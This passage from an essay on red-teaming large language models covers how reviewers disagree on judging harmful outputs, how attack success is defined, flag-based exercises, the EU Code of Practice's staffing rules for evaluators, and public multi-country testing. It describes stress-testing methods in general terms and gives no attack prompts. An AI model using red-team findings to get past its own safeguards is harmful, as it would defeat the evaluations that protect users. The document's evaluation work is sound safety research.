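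Some of the disagreement came from a lack of expertise. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a reviewer who knows no chemistry can't tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work. They also chose not to define "harmful" for the testers, so people applied their own standards.

Later studies with clearer criteria report much better agreement. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and reported kappas from 0.64 to 1.00. Reviewers disagreed about whether a reply was harmful in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, depending on the language. The perfect scores were for whether a model had refused, where reviewers only had to confirm what software had already flagged. The paper attributes the agreement to its written guidelines. If that is right, laboratories can reduce disagreement with such guidelines,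 though sharing them can also lead all the reviewers to make the same mistakes.

A single strict reviewer can greatly reduce a team's measured agreement. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), two people checked samples of an automated red team's results for the United States and India. Agreement was 0.962 on the American sample but 0.650 on the Indian one, where one reviewer was much more cautious about calling an attempt a success. Moving the cutoff by one point on the rating scale raised the agreement to 0.985. The two reviewers apparently ranked the replies in much the same order and differed only over where to set the cutoff for success.

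How a laboratory defines a successful attack can change its conclusions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that researchers often take their criteria from earlier datasets or software without stating them. It then applied eight ways of judging harmfulness to the same outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, changed which model looked safer. One person supplied the paper's human labels, so its evidence that the methods disagree is stronger than its evidence about which is right.

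One way around the problem is to look for failures that need no interpretation. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, did this in an exercise on leaks of private data, described in its *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). An attempt succeeded only if the participant obtained a hidden code, known as a flag, by permitted means. Any colleague can check a flag, so the result meets the conditions for a demonstrable answer. But a flag works only for harms that someone has anticipated and can plant in the system. There is no equivalent for a subtly insulting reply or a plan that might be deceptive.

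### Who does the testing now

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains staffing rules for evaluations of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting expected the relevant chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk it is testing. A team testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would need people who understand both AI evaluations and biology.

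The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed an established evaluation method; and three years of work in a relevant field. Evaluators should also get enough time, computing power and access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

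Signatories must bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to their own. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The company may not store or analyse the outsiders' test data without their permission.

Much of this fits the evidence on search. Specialists can raise the chance of finding hard faults, and outsiders may think of failures that the company's staff would miss. Staff can also find what outsiders miss, as when Anthropic's staff found attacks that hundreds of outsiders had not tried, so it makes sense for the Code to ask for both. However, its rules for evaluation teams cite no research on how teams perform. They call for "adequate staffing" without giving a number, and they don't specify whether evaluators should search separately or together, or how to merge their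 findings. A company could meet the requirements with several well-qualified people who all trained in the same place and miss the same faults.

Public bodies have mostly tested with larger and more varied groups. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three of the largest public exercises by outside testers. The first was a virtual pilot in autumn 2024 for the US standards agency NIST, run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The second took place alongside a security conference. The third was IMDA's first challenge in Singapore, where testers looked for cultural bias.

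For that challenge, IMDA brought together experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries. They tested four models for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries and found more than 1,000 successful prompts, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. More than 300 people from seven of the countries then took part online. Choosing testers from different countries is a sensible way to vary which faults each is likely to find, since someone who has never lived in Indonesia may not recognise an Indonesian stereotype. But the total number of successful prompts doesn't show whether the experts found more as a group than they would have separately.

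Anthropic's 2022 project remains useful as a laboratory's account of its own outside testers. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise their crowdworkers had, and they proposed asking specialised organisations to test particular kinds of harm. They also listed who should red-team, and why, among the field's open questions. The Code now sets out qualifications for who should do it. These may change, since the European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* a review at least every two years. If evaluators recorded each person's findings before any meeting, the reviewers would have some evidence to work with.
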